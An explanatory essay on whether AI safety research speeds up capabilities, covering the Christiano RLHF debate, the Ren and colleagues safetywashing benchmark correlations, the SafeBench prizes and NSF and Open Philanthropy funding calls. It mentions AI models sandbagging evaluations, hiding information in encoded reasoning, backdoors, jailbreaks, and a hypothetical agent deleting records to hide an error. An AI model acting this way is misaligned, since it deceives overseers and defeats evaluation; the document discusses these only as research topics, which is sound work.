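A third participant gave an example from architecture research. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) developed language models that rely much less on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each word to earlier ones. The paper tested candidate designs on simple recall tasks, one of which came from interpretability research on how transformers continue a repeated pattern, and introduced a new component to fix the failures it found. The participant expected more cases like this.

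The evidence on the other side was mostly a lack of examples, which Hendrycks and Woodside had already noted. Christiano's opponent could not name a leading model whose gain in accuracy came from interpretability. Christiano thought safety researchers' clever ideas were mostly irrelevant to progress, because companies gained more by spending on larger models. He thought the AI field had consistently overvalued ingenuity and undervalued scale.

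These exchanges took place in early 2023. The architecture paper shows that an explanation can lead to a design, but it doesn't show how many days this saved. A funder could reasonably treat t as small for, for example, a project that explains an existing model's deception, and ask harder questions about one that explains why some architectures learn faster than others.

### How much a small field can add

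Christiano also expected that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and completely ignored capability externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Even another 10% working directly on capabilities might add only 3%, because researchers get in one another's way and computing power limits what they can do.

An acceleration of 1% amounts to less than four days a year. If each month of acceleration adds 0.2 points of risk, which is an invented figure, the whole safety field would have to lower risk by about 0.024 points a year to offset this. Anyone who thinks safety research works at all will probably consider that easy to achieve. A similar informal estimate put the harm that safety work does by advancing capabilities at 1% to 10% of the work's value, which is enough to matter when choosing between two otherwise equal projects but seldom decisive in other cases.

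The objection is that researchers are not interchangeable. Some participants thought people worried about AI safety had produced an unusual share of the field's best ideas, with RLHF as the prime example. If a few projects account for most of the acceleration, an average across the field is a poor guide to the next proposal that resembles RLHF. Christiano allowed for this when he wrote that the details of a particular case could overturn his general expectation, though he thought few critics had looked at the details.

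### The value of a day's delay

Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but losing time matters more at some stages than at others. Christiano expected most effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to posing a danger, because only then can they study realistic deception. He added in a footnote that little work to reduce AI risk was happening in a typical week of 2018, so losing such a week did little harm.

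The harm from speeding up capabilities depends on which week of preparation is lost. If RLHF brought every later model forward by a week, researchers had one week less with the weak models of 2018 and just as long with each stronger generation, so safety work that needs strong models lost no time. But a legislature may take three years to pass a law, and a university five to train a researcher, however quickly models improve. These institutions lose the last week before the danger arrives. The value of d is therefore higher for a funder who expects institutions to provide most of the protection.

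Christiano also thought that delaying AI progress can make it faster later, which partly cancels the delay. If safety researchers avoid making AI useful, people will underestimate it for longer and then invest in a rush. He would rather see the first training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because spending would then have less room to jump. One commenter replied that people could instead decide not to rush. Another guess, which allowed for slower processes such as chip production and staff training, was that making AI look a year more advanced would bring the overall schedule forward by only half a year.

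Oliver was more concerned about the number of competitors. He thought AI would be harder to regulate if both Microsoft and Google were committed to the race. Someone answered that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and that sudden breakthroughs might make the public more willing to support regulation. Christiano considered an earlier awakening of this sort "plausibly positive". If so, d would be negative for that part of the effect, and any value of s would be large enough.

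The harm from speeding up AI by a week also depends on when it happens. Christiano judged that harm to be small in 2018, but by his own reasoning time becomes much more valuable as dangerous systems get closer. A funder deciding on a grant in 2026 should not reuse his 2018 estimate, even if it accepts every other step of his argument.

### Adoption and secrecy

Companies will use a safety method that makes a product better, which is a clear advantage. One defender of RLHF recalled that a decade earlier, alignment researchers had despaired of writing human values into a reward function by hand. By the time of the debate, people assumed that companies would train advanced systems with something like human feedback, which he counted as progress. A critic replied that learning from feedback was among the oldest ideas in the field and did not address the hard problems. Both may be right, since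 early adoption adds to s only if the method is still worth using on dangerous models.

Researchers can also withhold results to try to limit the acceleration while keeping the safety benefit. Christiano praised Anthropic for training a chatbot much like ChatGPT long before ChatGPT came out and using it for research without publicity, even though the company believed that demonstrations would help it raise money. He thought critics should object to a laboratory that generates hype rather than to the safety research that made its product possible.

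Secrecy also reduces the safety benefit of research, because other safety researchers can't build on work they haven't seen. Suppose that withholding the invented project's results removes the three-day acceleration but halves the safety benefit. The net gain is then 0.025 points, slightly less than the 0.03 from publishing. Secrecy becomes the better choice when the harm from acceleration exceeds half of the safety benefit, which in this example means an acceleration of more than 3.75 days.

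People also disagree about how much secrecy delays progress. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* claims that the time between a small circle discovering something and it becoming widely known "drastically" slowed progress. A reader replied to the post by asking what reason there was to believe that. Secrets may not last long either. One advocate of restraint pointed out that researchers can take what they know from a safety laboratory to a less careful company, and thought that only military-style penalties would stop them.

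### The case for stopping safety research

Some people go further and argue that AI safety research should stop. They say the research still solves only easy problems and gives companies free results that speed up capabilities. In their view, a safety researcher who makes a model more reliable gives its maker another reason to keep scaling, while the problems that could cause a catastrophe remain unsolved.

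Opponents mainly argued that there are too few safety researchers to speed up capabilities much. They estimated that more than ten people work on capabilities for each one who works on extreme risks. If the two groups are equally able, moving every safety researcher to capabilities would advance that work by less than 10% and leave nobody working on safety. Others said that most safety research doesn't make models larger or training more efficient, so it can't accelerate progress much as long as scale drives it. They accepted that some safety research at companies makes models more usable, but saw little sign of this elsewhere.

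Critics who believe that nobody can control a superhuman system would still object, because for them s is zero and any acceleration makes the project harmful. Christiano agreed that there would be a powerful argument against RLHF if his whole approach to alignment were impractical, since most of RLHF's benefits would then be unreal, but he didn't believe it was impractical. He accepted that a model might learn to deceive its trainers despite simple countermeasures, but thought existing arguments didn't justify putting the probability at 90% rather than 50%.

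A more moderate critic proposed instead that safety research should bring a working solution closer by more than it brings dangerous AI closer. A project that saves a month of alignment work and brings dangerous AI three days closer would qualify, provided that the eventual solution needs that work. He doubted that much current research met this condition, since he knew of almost nobody with a specific account of how today's work on language models would lead to safe AGI.

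Another suggestion was to work only on problems that will appear in more powerful systems, which companies have less reason to solve now. Critics asked how researchers could identify such problems in advance, or study them without the systems that have them. Christiano's list of priorities is a partial answer. He wanted work on rare, high-stakes failures, on questions where human judges can't easily tell whether an answer is right, and on small-scale examples of models that behave well until they can get away with behaving badly. One commenter warned that the most realistic examples of such models might need the same abilities that would make a future system dangerous, so each project on the list would still need to be checked individually.

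## Measuring which safety benchmarks track general capability

Christiano and his critics had to guess how much a project helped safety and how much time was lost because of it. Capability correlation is easier to establish because anyone with enough test scores can calculate it. Ren and colleagues calculated it in 2024 for dozens of safety benchmarks. They wanted to know which scores a developer could raise simply by training a larger model, because the developer could then present that model as safer, a practice they called safetywashing. Their paper applies Hendrycks and Mazeika's earlier rule about research methods to benchmarks.

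Safetywashing can be unintentional. Ren and colleagues think work by a well-known safety team often passes as safety research because of who wrote it, even when it is "one reframing and a new author list away" from looking like an ordinary capabilities paper. They also blame public relations, especially when a company is under pressure from regulators. They give examples but don't count cases, so the paper shows how easily safetywashing could happen but not how common it is.

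### The general capabilities score

The calculation starts with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each of twelve ordinary benchmarks. The benchmarks include MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a passage). Ren and colleagues made one table for 26 chat models, which developers have trained to follow instructions, and another for 27 base models, which have mostly just learned to continue text.

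A score of 60 may be excellent on one benchmark and poor on another, so the next step is to standardise each benchmark's column by subtracting the column's average and dividing by its standard deviation. A standardised score of 1 means that a model scored one standard deviation above the average for the models in the table.

Principal component analysis turns the twelve standardised scores into one. It finds the set of weights that spreads the models out as widely as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The result is

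capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where each z is a standardised score and each w is its weight. If there were only two benchmarks and they rose together, the weights would be equal, at about 0.71 each. A model with standardised scores of 1.2 and 0.8 would get 0.71 × 1.2 + 0.71 × 0.8, or about 1.4. With twelve benchmarks, those that agree best with the others get more weight. A plain average would probably rank the models in much the same order.

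This first component explained 70.8% of the variance among chat models and 78.3% among base models. The remaining variance comes from differences that a single number can't express, such as a model being good at mathematics but poor at common sense. As a check, the score was compared with estimates of the computing power used to train each base model. The correlation was 96.5%, although the score uses no information about computing power.

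The score is rougher for individual models. Among the chat models, Qwen-1.5 72B scored 0.76 and the much smaller Llama-3 8B scored 1.10. Among the base versions, Qwen scored higher, at 2.14 to Llama's 0.43. The order of two models with similar scores could easily change if the researchers chose different tests.

### From ranks to a correlation

The last step compares the capabilities score with each safety benchmark, after reversing some benchmarks so that a higher score always means safer. Ren and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which looks only at the order of the models. When no two models tie, the formula is

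ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if they are exactly reversed. In the invented example below, 5 is the best rank.

| Model | Capability rank | Rank on safety test X | d² for X | Rank on safety test Y | d² for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
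| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 2 | | 14 |

For five models, n(n² − 1) is 5 × 24, or 120. Test X therefore has a correlation of 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, and test Y has 1 − 84/120 = 0.3.

Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders. Five of those orders give a correlation of 0.9 or more, and 41 give 0.3 or more, so a correlation of at least 0.3 would turn up by chance about a third of the time. Chance matters less with 26 models, though a correlation still has to reach roughly 0.39 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. Even that threshold is too lenient, because the test assumes the models are independent, and eight of the 26 chat models are different sizes of Qwen-1.5.

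Ren and colleagues report correlations as percentages, so 0.9 becomes 90%, and they call anything below 40% low. For comparison, they note that mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, correlate at 81.5%, and that the average correlation between two capability benchmarks in their chat-model data was 67.5%.

### Results by area

The table gives the main results for chat models. Ren and colleagues compared the two calibration measures with MMLU accuracy instead of the general score.

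| Area | Benchmark | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Preference alignment | MT-Bench, quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| Preference alignment | LMSYS Chatbot Arena, users' votes between two models | 62.1% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 81.2% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY, questions about long passages | 88.8% |
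| Static adversarial robustness | ANLI, questions written to fool older models | 81.5% |
| Static adversarial robustness | AdvGLUE, questions with typos and swapped words | 65.5% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS, recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% |
| Calibration | Root-mean-square calibration error | 20.1% |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs, stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval, group differences in decisions | 33.2% |
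| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
| Jailbreaks | Three collections of attacks | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Moral behaviour | MACHIAVELLI, conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Moral behaviour | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Weapons knowledge | WMDP, in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks examined correlated highly with general capability. TruthfulQA correlates more closely with the general capability score than MATH does (61.5%), even though MATH is one of the twelve tests that make up the score.

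Robustness benchmarks differ in how closely they track general capability. ANLI and AdvGLUE are fixed sets of questions that people or programs built to defeat earlier models. They may once have measured something distinct, but by 2024 scores on them mostly reflected general ability. Resistance to jailbreaks did not follow this pattern. Image models showed a similar split: accuracy on a set of naturally confusing photographs had a correlation of 97.9% with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to an attack that calculates tiny changes to each image had a correlation of −41.8%.

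The ethics results suggest that models get better at recognising what is right without becoming more inclined to do it. Ren and colleagues propose this distinction between knowledge and behaviour, but warn against assuming it holds for a new benchmark without measuring. MACHIAVELLI is weak evidence for the distinction because the models' scores hardly differed.

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they can't easily judge. In an oversight experiment, researchers may use hard questions to test whether a person with an AI assistant can tell good answers from bad ones. A model's own accuracy on those questions doesn't measure how well the supervision worked. The high capability correlations for GPQA and QuALITY therefore aren't enough to support the conclusion Ren and colleagues drew from them, that many oversight methods are repackaged capability work.

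The paper also gives intuitive arguments for and against most areas and concludes that such arguments predict the correlations poorly. But Ren and colleagues didn't ask anyone to make predictions before seeing the data. They also skipped the arguments about weapons knowledge because the correlation would obviously be negative, and that intuitive prediction was correct.

### One dataset, several correlations

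The 81.2% for TruthfulQA comes from the multiple-choice version. Ren and colleagues also had chat models write their own answers, which another model judged. Truthfulness alone had only a 32.8% correlation with capability, because a weak model can stay truthful by declining to comment. When answers also had to be informative, the correlation rose to 72.9%. A grant officer who hears that truthfulness improves with scale therefore needs to know how the researchers scored it.

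Calibration shows why the scoring matters so much. The Brier score, a standard measure of how good a forecaster's probabilities are, is the sum of two terms:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement term

The calibration error is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and p, how often it is right at that confidence. The refinement term is the average of p(1 − p). Suppose one model is always 70% confident and is right 70% of the time, while another is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their Brier scores equal their refinement terms, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Lower scores are better, so the second model appears much better calibrated when it is only more accurate.

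Ren and colleagues recommend the root-mean-square calibration error, which leaves out the refinement term. But its correlation with accuracy still varied by subject, from 20.1% on MMLU to 38.6% on a set of medical questions and 47.9% on questions about everyday physical situations. The last figure is above their cutoff for a low correlation.

### Advice to researchers and funders

Ren and colleagues ask creators of safety benchmarks to report how strongly scores correlate with capability, and to design benchmarks where that correlation is low. They ask companies not to claim a safety improvement based on a benchmark whose scores rise with capability anyway. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, they say that safety research should prioritise metrics that are not highly correlated with scale.

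The paper's reasoning comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton observed that methods able to use more computing power keep overtaking cleverer methods that can't. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post summarising the paper, applies this reasoning to budgets. It argues that if AI systems begin to do AI research themselves, safety teams may have little computing power and little time to decide how to use it. The post warns that without clear standards, priorities will depend on accidents such as what one grantmaker is "excited about".

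The post also describes the ideal as finding training techniques that make as many safety properties as possible rise with capability. If everyone adopted such a technique for robustness, robustness would become more correlated with capability, and researchers could move to other problems. So a high correlation can mean either that a problem never needed safety research or that safety research has largely solved it. A funder would want to know which before cutting the budget, particularly if the solution needs people to maintain it.

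### What a grantmaker can infer

The models in the study date from 2023 and 2024. The main analysis left out closed models for technical reasons, and when Ren and colleagues added GPT-4o in an appendix, it was clearly ahead of all the others. The figures therefore describe open models from that period, and a funder using the method in 2026 should recalculate them with current models.

There is good reason to expect these correlations to change as models improve. According to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, truthfulness was less correlated with scale among weaker models, and sycophancy will probably become more correlated with scale too. If it does, a problem that looked like an excellent use of safety money in 2024 would later fail the criterion for safety funding.

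The choice of models matters even within a single year. The next table compares base and chat models on the same benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | −79.2% | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 30.8% | −37.3% |
| CrowS-Pairs | −31.6% | 28.5% |
| IFEval, following exact instructions | 16.6% | 57.8% |

Ren and colleagues report that their findings generally don't change markedly with base models. That holds for TruthfulQA and GPQA, but two of the bias results change sign. The jailbreak result is the most useful to a grantmaker. More capable base models were much more likely to go along with harmful requests, and the pattern was far weaker among chat models, probably because developers train them to refuse. If developers got better at this with each new generation, the correlation between capability and refusal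 could become positive, and a grantmaker might attribute the results of safety work to scale.

For the same reason, someone could get the answer they wanted by choosing which models to include. A fairer test would compare models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. This removes much of the influence of safety training but leaves fewer models to compare.

The correlation also describes a benchmark, whereas a grant officer has to judge a project. A research team may improve the calibration of one fixed model without changing its accuracy, and Ren and colleagues accept that even the Brier score may isolate calibration when used this way. The 95.5% figure is a reason to distrust a comparison between different models, but not a reason to reject the team's proposal.

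A high correlation also doesn't show that a property will be good enough by the time it is needed. Suppose four generations of a model resist 60%, 65%, 70% and 75% of attempts to hijack them through a web page. If their capability scores also rise in equal steps, the correlation is 1. A company that wants the model to handle its customers' bank accounts may need 99.9%, which at this rate is five generations away. A second set of models that resisted 60.1%, 60.2%, 60.3% and 60.4% would have the same correlation but would barely be improving.

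The size of the improvement therefore matters as much as the order of the models. The paper mentions slope, or how steeply a safety score rises with capability, but a reader of the forum post complained that the methods section never explains slope. The reader suggested reporting how much scores vary between models alongside the correlation. That would also help a funder, and it takes no extra effort to calculate.

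### Low correlation and poor measurement

A benchmark that awarded points by coin toss would have about zero correlation with capability, so it would pass the test that Ren and colleagues propose despite being useless. They acknowledge that the test doesn't distinguish good benchmarks from bad ones.

In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and compared them with how engineers measure risk in older fields, where risk depends on both a harm's likelihood and its severity. They found that 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the share of tests a model passes. Only 36 distinguish between more and less serious harms, and 14 of those give a principled reason for where they set the boundaries.

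They also criticize the use of proxies for harm. A benchmark may measure how often a model refuses requests or how toxic a classifier rates its answers to be, but halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. They recommend combining failure rates with estimates of how often dangerous situations arise in real use. In their illustration, systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in the risk they pose in deployment.

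Jailbreak benchmarks, which cover one of the areas Ren and colleagues want funders to favour, had low correlations with general capability, but many of them use fixed prompts. Yu and colleagues class such tests as "known knowns", meaning that they test predefined risks with predetermined triggers, and found that 81% of the benchmarks they reviewed were of this kind. A funder who looked only at correlation could keep paying for more fixed-prompt tests.

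Yu and colleagues found only two benchmarks that look for unforeseen risks. One was a 2023 project led by Ethan Perez, in which language models wrote test questions that revealed new failures. The sycophancy test that Ren and colleagues used comes from the same project, and it had one of their most strongly negative correlations with general capability. This is only one example, but it suggests that a funder looking for problems that persist with scale might do well to fund open-ended searches. Nobody can calculate a correlation before such a search, because the benchmark doesn't exist yet.

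### The SafeBench prizes

The clearest case of a funder backing the idea with money is SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks and several of his co-authors work, ran it with funding from Schmidt Sciences. It opened in March 2024 and closed in February 2025. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports nearly 100 submissions and eight winners, who shared $250,000.

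SafeBench required entrants to delineate safety and capabilities clearly, so that the prizes would encourage the first without also encouraging the second. That is the principle behind capability correlation, but it doesn't require anyone to calculate one. *Challenges or prizes related to top problems*, a public list of competitions, gives six criteria for SafeBench:

- how clearly the benchmark assesses safety
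- whether better scores on it would do any good
- whether its scores are fine-grained
- how easily researchers can evaluate models with it
- whether it is suitably difficult
- whether the entry comes with code

The summary of the competition's guidelines does not mention correlation, though the full guidelines may have. The competition opened four months before *Safetywashing* appeared, so the organisers could hardly have expected entrants to use the paper's method from the start.

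| Winner | Prize | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Whether a model can solve 40 professional-level hacking exercises |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether agents can do 97 tasks with untrusted data without obeying instructions an attacker has planted in it |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | How well different methods of planting hidden behaviour in a model work |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Whether agents can exploit 40 critical flaws in real web applications |
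| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether text jailbreaks also work on models that accept images |
| Poser | $20,000 | Whether researchers can find the deceptive model in each of 324 pairs by examining its internals |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | $20,000 | How much a model knows about itself and its circumstances |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Whether a model can find and correct errors in laboratory protocols |

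JailBreakV and AgentDojo fit the advice fairly well, since both concern attacks that a more capable model won't necessarily resist. Poser fits the intent of the advice, but it scores a detection method, so it produces no ranking of models to correlate with general capability. Cybench, CVE-Bench, the Situational Awareness Dataset and BioLP-bench measure abilities that could be dangerous. These four won $110,000 in total, or 44% of the prize money.

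Cybench is the hardest of these to reconcile with the criterion. It measures a capability, so it passes easily only if a low score counts as safe, as with weapons knowledge. But the same reversal works for any capability test. The general-knowledge test MMLU had a correlation of 83.2% with the capabilities score. Counting low MMLU scores as safe would change this to −83.2%, within the range for weapons knowledge, even though a lack of general knowledge is not a safety property.

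The weapons benchmark has a better claim to being a safety benchmark than MMLU with its scores reversed, because researchers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact, and can use the benchmark to check whether they succeeded. Removing hacking skill is less attractive because people who defend computer systems need much of the same skill.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* distinguishes "hill-climbing" benchmarks, which researchers try to score well on, from "diagnostic" ones, which show whether a model has reached a certain level of capability. It says its analysis is about the hill-climbing kind. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic and the US and UK government AI safety institutes have all used Cybench to evaluate frontier models. This diagnostic use is a good reason for a safety funder to pay for the benchmark, regardless of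 how closely its scores correlate with general capability.

However, the distinction depends on how people use a benchmark after its release, and Ren and colleagues themselves argue that such norms are weak. The BBQ bias test includes a set of unambiguous questions as a comparison, not as a measure of bias, but Google DeepMind reported results on those questions as a safety metric for its Gemma models. Similarly, nothing prevents a developer from training a model to do better on Cybench. A model might also deliberately underperform on it (known as sandbagging) and appear less dangerous than it is.

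The prizes rewarded finished work, and a team could enter a benchmark it had already published if it came out after the competition opened. Some of the money therefore probably went to research that would have been done anyway. To learn whether a correlation rule changes what researchers build, a funder would have to announce the rule before researchers start work.

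## Exclusions and preferences in the calls of Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation

Researchers read a call for proposals before they design their projects, so a rule about capabilities in the call can affect the work. The US National Science Foundation included such a rule in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a call it issued in February 2023. The call offered American universities and nonprofits $20 million over two years for research on the safety of systems that include machine learning, such as self-driving cars and medical software. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were partners in the programme, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for it. A project could receive up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four if the researchers planned to experiment on a real system.

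### Safety as a by-product of better performance

The foundation excluded proposals that would make systems safer "primarily as a downstream effect" of better results on ordinary performance measures, and gave accuracy on standard tasks as an example of such a measure.

The exclusion depends on how a project makes a system safer. Suppose a team wants to train a more accurate image classifier for a self-driving car, so that the car recognises more pedestrians and hits fewer of them. This proposal is out of scope because the safety gain would come from accuracy. A proposal to make the car slow down whenever its classifier receives an unfamiliar image is in scope, because the car would become safer even if the classifier recognised no more pedestrians than before.

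The word "primarily" leaves room for projects that do some of both. If ordinary models gain a known number of points of safety for each point of capability, a reviewer could estimate how much of a safety gain comes from better performance:

downstream share = (trend × capability gain) ÷ safety gain

Suppose safety scores across models rise one point for each point of capability, and "primarily" means more than half. If a method adds 15 points of safety and 10 of capability, 10/15 of its safety gain, or 67%, is downstream of capability. The foundation would exclude this method, even though it meets the looser of Hendrycks and Mazeika's two standards by improving safety more than the trend predicts. A method that adds 25 points of safety and 10 of capability has a downstream share of 40%. It would be in scope, even though it fails their stricter standard by making the model noticeably more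 capable. The foundation didn't ask anyone to do this calculation, and a trend across models can't prove how one method works, but the clause clearly differs from both standards.

AI safety researchers disagreed from the start about what the clause excluded. The forum post that announced the programme to them cited the clause as proof that the foundation had ruled out research with high capability externalities. A commenter replied that the foundation had ruled out only work that makes systems safer by making them less incompetent. On that reading, a researcher could still propose to improve a model's situational awareness (its knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it), or to build tools for understanding models that would help capabilities more than safety.

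The wording supports the commenter. A project can have a large capability externality even if its safety benefit comes from elsewhere. The foundation wrote in the same document that safety may require both ways to interpret a model's internal logic and methods for "improving the performance" of a system by adapting that logic directly. A general bar on externalities would have excluded some of this work. The announcement mentions a year of negotiation, so its author may have known what the drafters intended, but applicants had to go by the text.

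Both readings would exclude a proposal to build a more accurate model and present it as safer. They differ most over interpretability, where a project might help a safety team understand a model's errors and also help engineers fix them. A reviewer who followed the commenter's reading would fund such a project, while one who followed the announcement would first ask how much it would help the engineers.

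Applicants had to include four sections, covering the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan, and validation. The foundation returned proposals without review if any section was missing. No section had to estimate the project's effect on ordinary performance, but applicants did have to state in plain English what they meant by safety and explain how they would establish how safe a system was by that definition. These requirements make it harder to pass off an accuracy gain as a safety gain.

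The foundation also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, without giving a reason in its programme description. This exclusion is in tension with the following year's results from Ren and colleagues, which suggested that resistance to jailbreaks was a good use of safety money. Under the foundation's rules, a grant officer would have had to turn down a project to defend AI agents against adaptive attackers, and probably also one that taught chatbots more facts to stop them from repeating misconceptions.

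Researchers could still study hostile conditions, as long as no hostile person was involved. The National Science Foundation wanted safety guarantees that hold in "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic) operating environments". *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* announced the first round of awards, worth $10.9 million in total, to 11 projects, including a University of Virginia project that uses rare but realistic scenarios to make self-driving software fail.

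### Competent violations

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research had twice the budget of the National Science Foundation's call and much more detailed preferences. Open Philanthropy starred eight of its 21 research areas as favourites. Most of these concern models that break rules or deceive people, and ways of catching or preventing this. It marked three other areas with a dagger, meaning that reviewers would set a high bar and that applicants with a choice should pick another area. A companion guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), gives the criteria for each area.

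One starred area covered inputs that cause language models to break their developers' rules. Eligible projects had to focus on what Open Philanthropy called competent violations, in which a model skilfully pursues an undesirable goal. Projects about models that hallucinate, misunderstand a request or make a mistake did not qualify.

Suppose a company tells its AI agent never to delete customer records. The agent fails incompetently if it deletes some because it confused two folders, and competently if it deletes them to hide an earlier error and tries a second command when the first one fails. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that there is no bright line between the two, but it associated competent failure with actions that serve the same goal at several points in time or across variations in the situation. To tell the two agents apart, a researcher could rename the folders and run the test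 again. The confused agent will probably leave the records alone, while the other will probably find and delete them.

This is also why Open Philanthropy preferred experiments on agents. An agent that takes twenty steps provides much more evidence about whether it was pursuing a goal than a chatbot that gives one forbidden answer.

Open Philanthropy's stated reason was that it expected incompetent failures "to resolve over time" as developers make their models more generally capable. *Safetywashing* applies the same reasoning to benchmarks instead of types of failure. Open Philanthropy offered no measurements to support its forecast, although Ren and colleagues had already found that more capable models did better on many tests of knowledge and comprehension. But those tests mostly consist of single questions, and an agent that has to get all of a hundred steps right can still fail often.

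A falling error rate doesn't guarantee fewer accidents either. Suppose agents do a million tasks a year and make a serious mistake in 1% of them, causing 10,000 accidents. Better agents that make a serious mistake in only 0.1% of tasks would cause 100,000 accidents if people trusted them with 100 million tasks a year. Open Philanthropy could reply that companies will work on such mistakes anyway because customers complain about them, but that would be an argument from neglectedness, which it didn't make here.

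The case for studying competent violations is stronger than the case for ignoring incompetent ones. A weak model can't carry out a plan to deceive its supervisors, so such deception becomes possible only as models improve. Whether it also becomes more frequent depends on how well developers train against it.

In research on alternatives to adversarial training, Open Philanthropy preferred a focus on competent violations but didn't require it, and its reason was different. It thought that ruling out competent violations might be easier than ruling out every kind of failure. Its example was a model that never gives competent help with making a bomb. Such a model could still produce a garbled and useless recipe. Open Philanthropy also preferred a focus on competent violations in research on backdoors, or Trojans.

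Open Philanthropy shared some of the National Science Foundation's reluctance to fund work on adversaries. It said it cared more about violations that nobody is trying to cause than about deliberate attacks. But this was only a preference, and Open Philanthropy still invited proposals to build harder tests of whether agents can be talked into harmful tasks.

Open Philanthropy also supported some tests that models were bound to do better on. It expected models to "saturate" many of the existing tests relating to whether they can hide dangerous behaviour until after release, meaning that scores would get too close to the maximum to be informative, so it asked for harder versions. For example, researchers had already tested whether models can recognise their own writing in typical cases, and Open Philanthropy wanted to know how easily someone could fool the models. A funder that applied capability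 correlation mechanically might have dropped the subject, even though a higher score here means that a model is better equipped to deceive its evaluators.

### Beyond the commercial frontier

A language model does some of its reasoning inside the network, during the forward pass that produces each word or piece of a word. It can also reason in a chain of thought, which is text it writes before answering. People can read this text much more easily than they can interpret the network, so Open Philanthropy invited methods for training models that are very weak in a single forward pass but much stronger when they write out their reasoning.

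Companies had already moved toward written reasoning for commercial reasons. Open Philanthropy mentioned OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's r1, which reason at length in text, and noted that such models showed impressive abilities for their size. It required proposals in this area to go "beyond the commercial frontier", meaning that they had to push further toward written reasoning than companies already had reason to. Applicants could do this by comparing their method with a model that already relied heavily on written reasoning, or by doing fundamental research on less capable models.

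This is a neglectedness test whose results change with the industry, because the comparison is always with what companies are doing at the time. It doesn't limit capability gains. For example, Open Philanthropy said that proposals should widen the gap between a model's performance with and without a chain of thought. Suppose a model scores 70 with a chain of thought and 40 without one. Team A lowers only the score without a chain of thought, to 20. Team B raises only the score with one, to 90. Both teams have widened the gap from 30 points to 50, but Team B has also built a more capable model.

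The requirement that the model be very weak in a single forward pass favours Team A. If Team B also met the requirement, perhaps by starting from a weaker model, its higher score would count in its favour. A small model that reasons well in text is cheap to run, so a company might well want Team B's method.

In two other areas, Open Philanthropy used neglectedness more loosely, to mean how few researchers work on something. It limited one area to encoded reasoning, in which a model hides information it needs for a task in ordinary-looking text, partly because most research on whether written reasoning is faithful had neglected this possibility. In the area on how networks represent concepts, it was less likely to fund small changes to sparse autoencoders, then the most widely studied method. Both rules spread researchers across a subject, but neither depends on what companies would pay for.

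### No general bar on speeding up capabilities

None of the 21 descriptions contains a general rule against research that advances capabilities, and in one starred area Open Philanthropy welcomed work that might advance them. It wanted researchers to use knowledge of a model's internals to get the best possible performance out of it during capability tests. Evaluators need such methods because a model may deliberately underperform and because they may not know how to prompt it well. Open Philanthropy added that strong versions of these methods could serve as "post-training capability augmentation". For example, finding and removing the parts of a network that contribute only noise could improve the model's performance.

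An engineer could use the same method to improve a product. In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside recommended transparency research partly because its findings hadn't helped anyone improve a model. Three years later, a major funder was asking for findings that would help improve models. The project does have a safety purpose, since a test that underestimates a model's abilities may lead a company to release it without enough protection. But a grant officer who applied the stricter standard would have had to reject the project or ask the researchers not to share the method.

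Open Philanthropy also wanted theories of why neural networks generalise so well, which would interest anyone who builds such networks. It said these theories could help people predict how superintelligent systems behave, and didn't discuss other uses.

When Open Philanthropy did mention a safety method's effect on capability, it usually worried about a loss. It objected to adversarial training partly because the method "degrades general capabilities". It hoped that designers of more transparent models would give up only a little performance. Among entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, it preferred those with some chance of using computing power as efficiently as current language models. These preferences make sense for a funder that wants companies to adopt the results, because companies are unlikely to use a safe design that performs much worse than its rivals. They also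 gave applicants a reason to present their methods as competitive.

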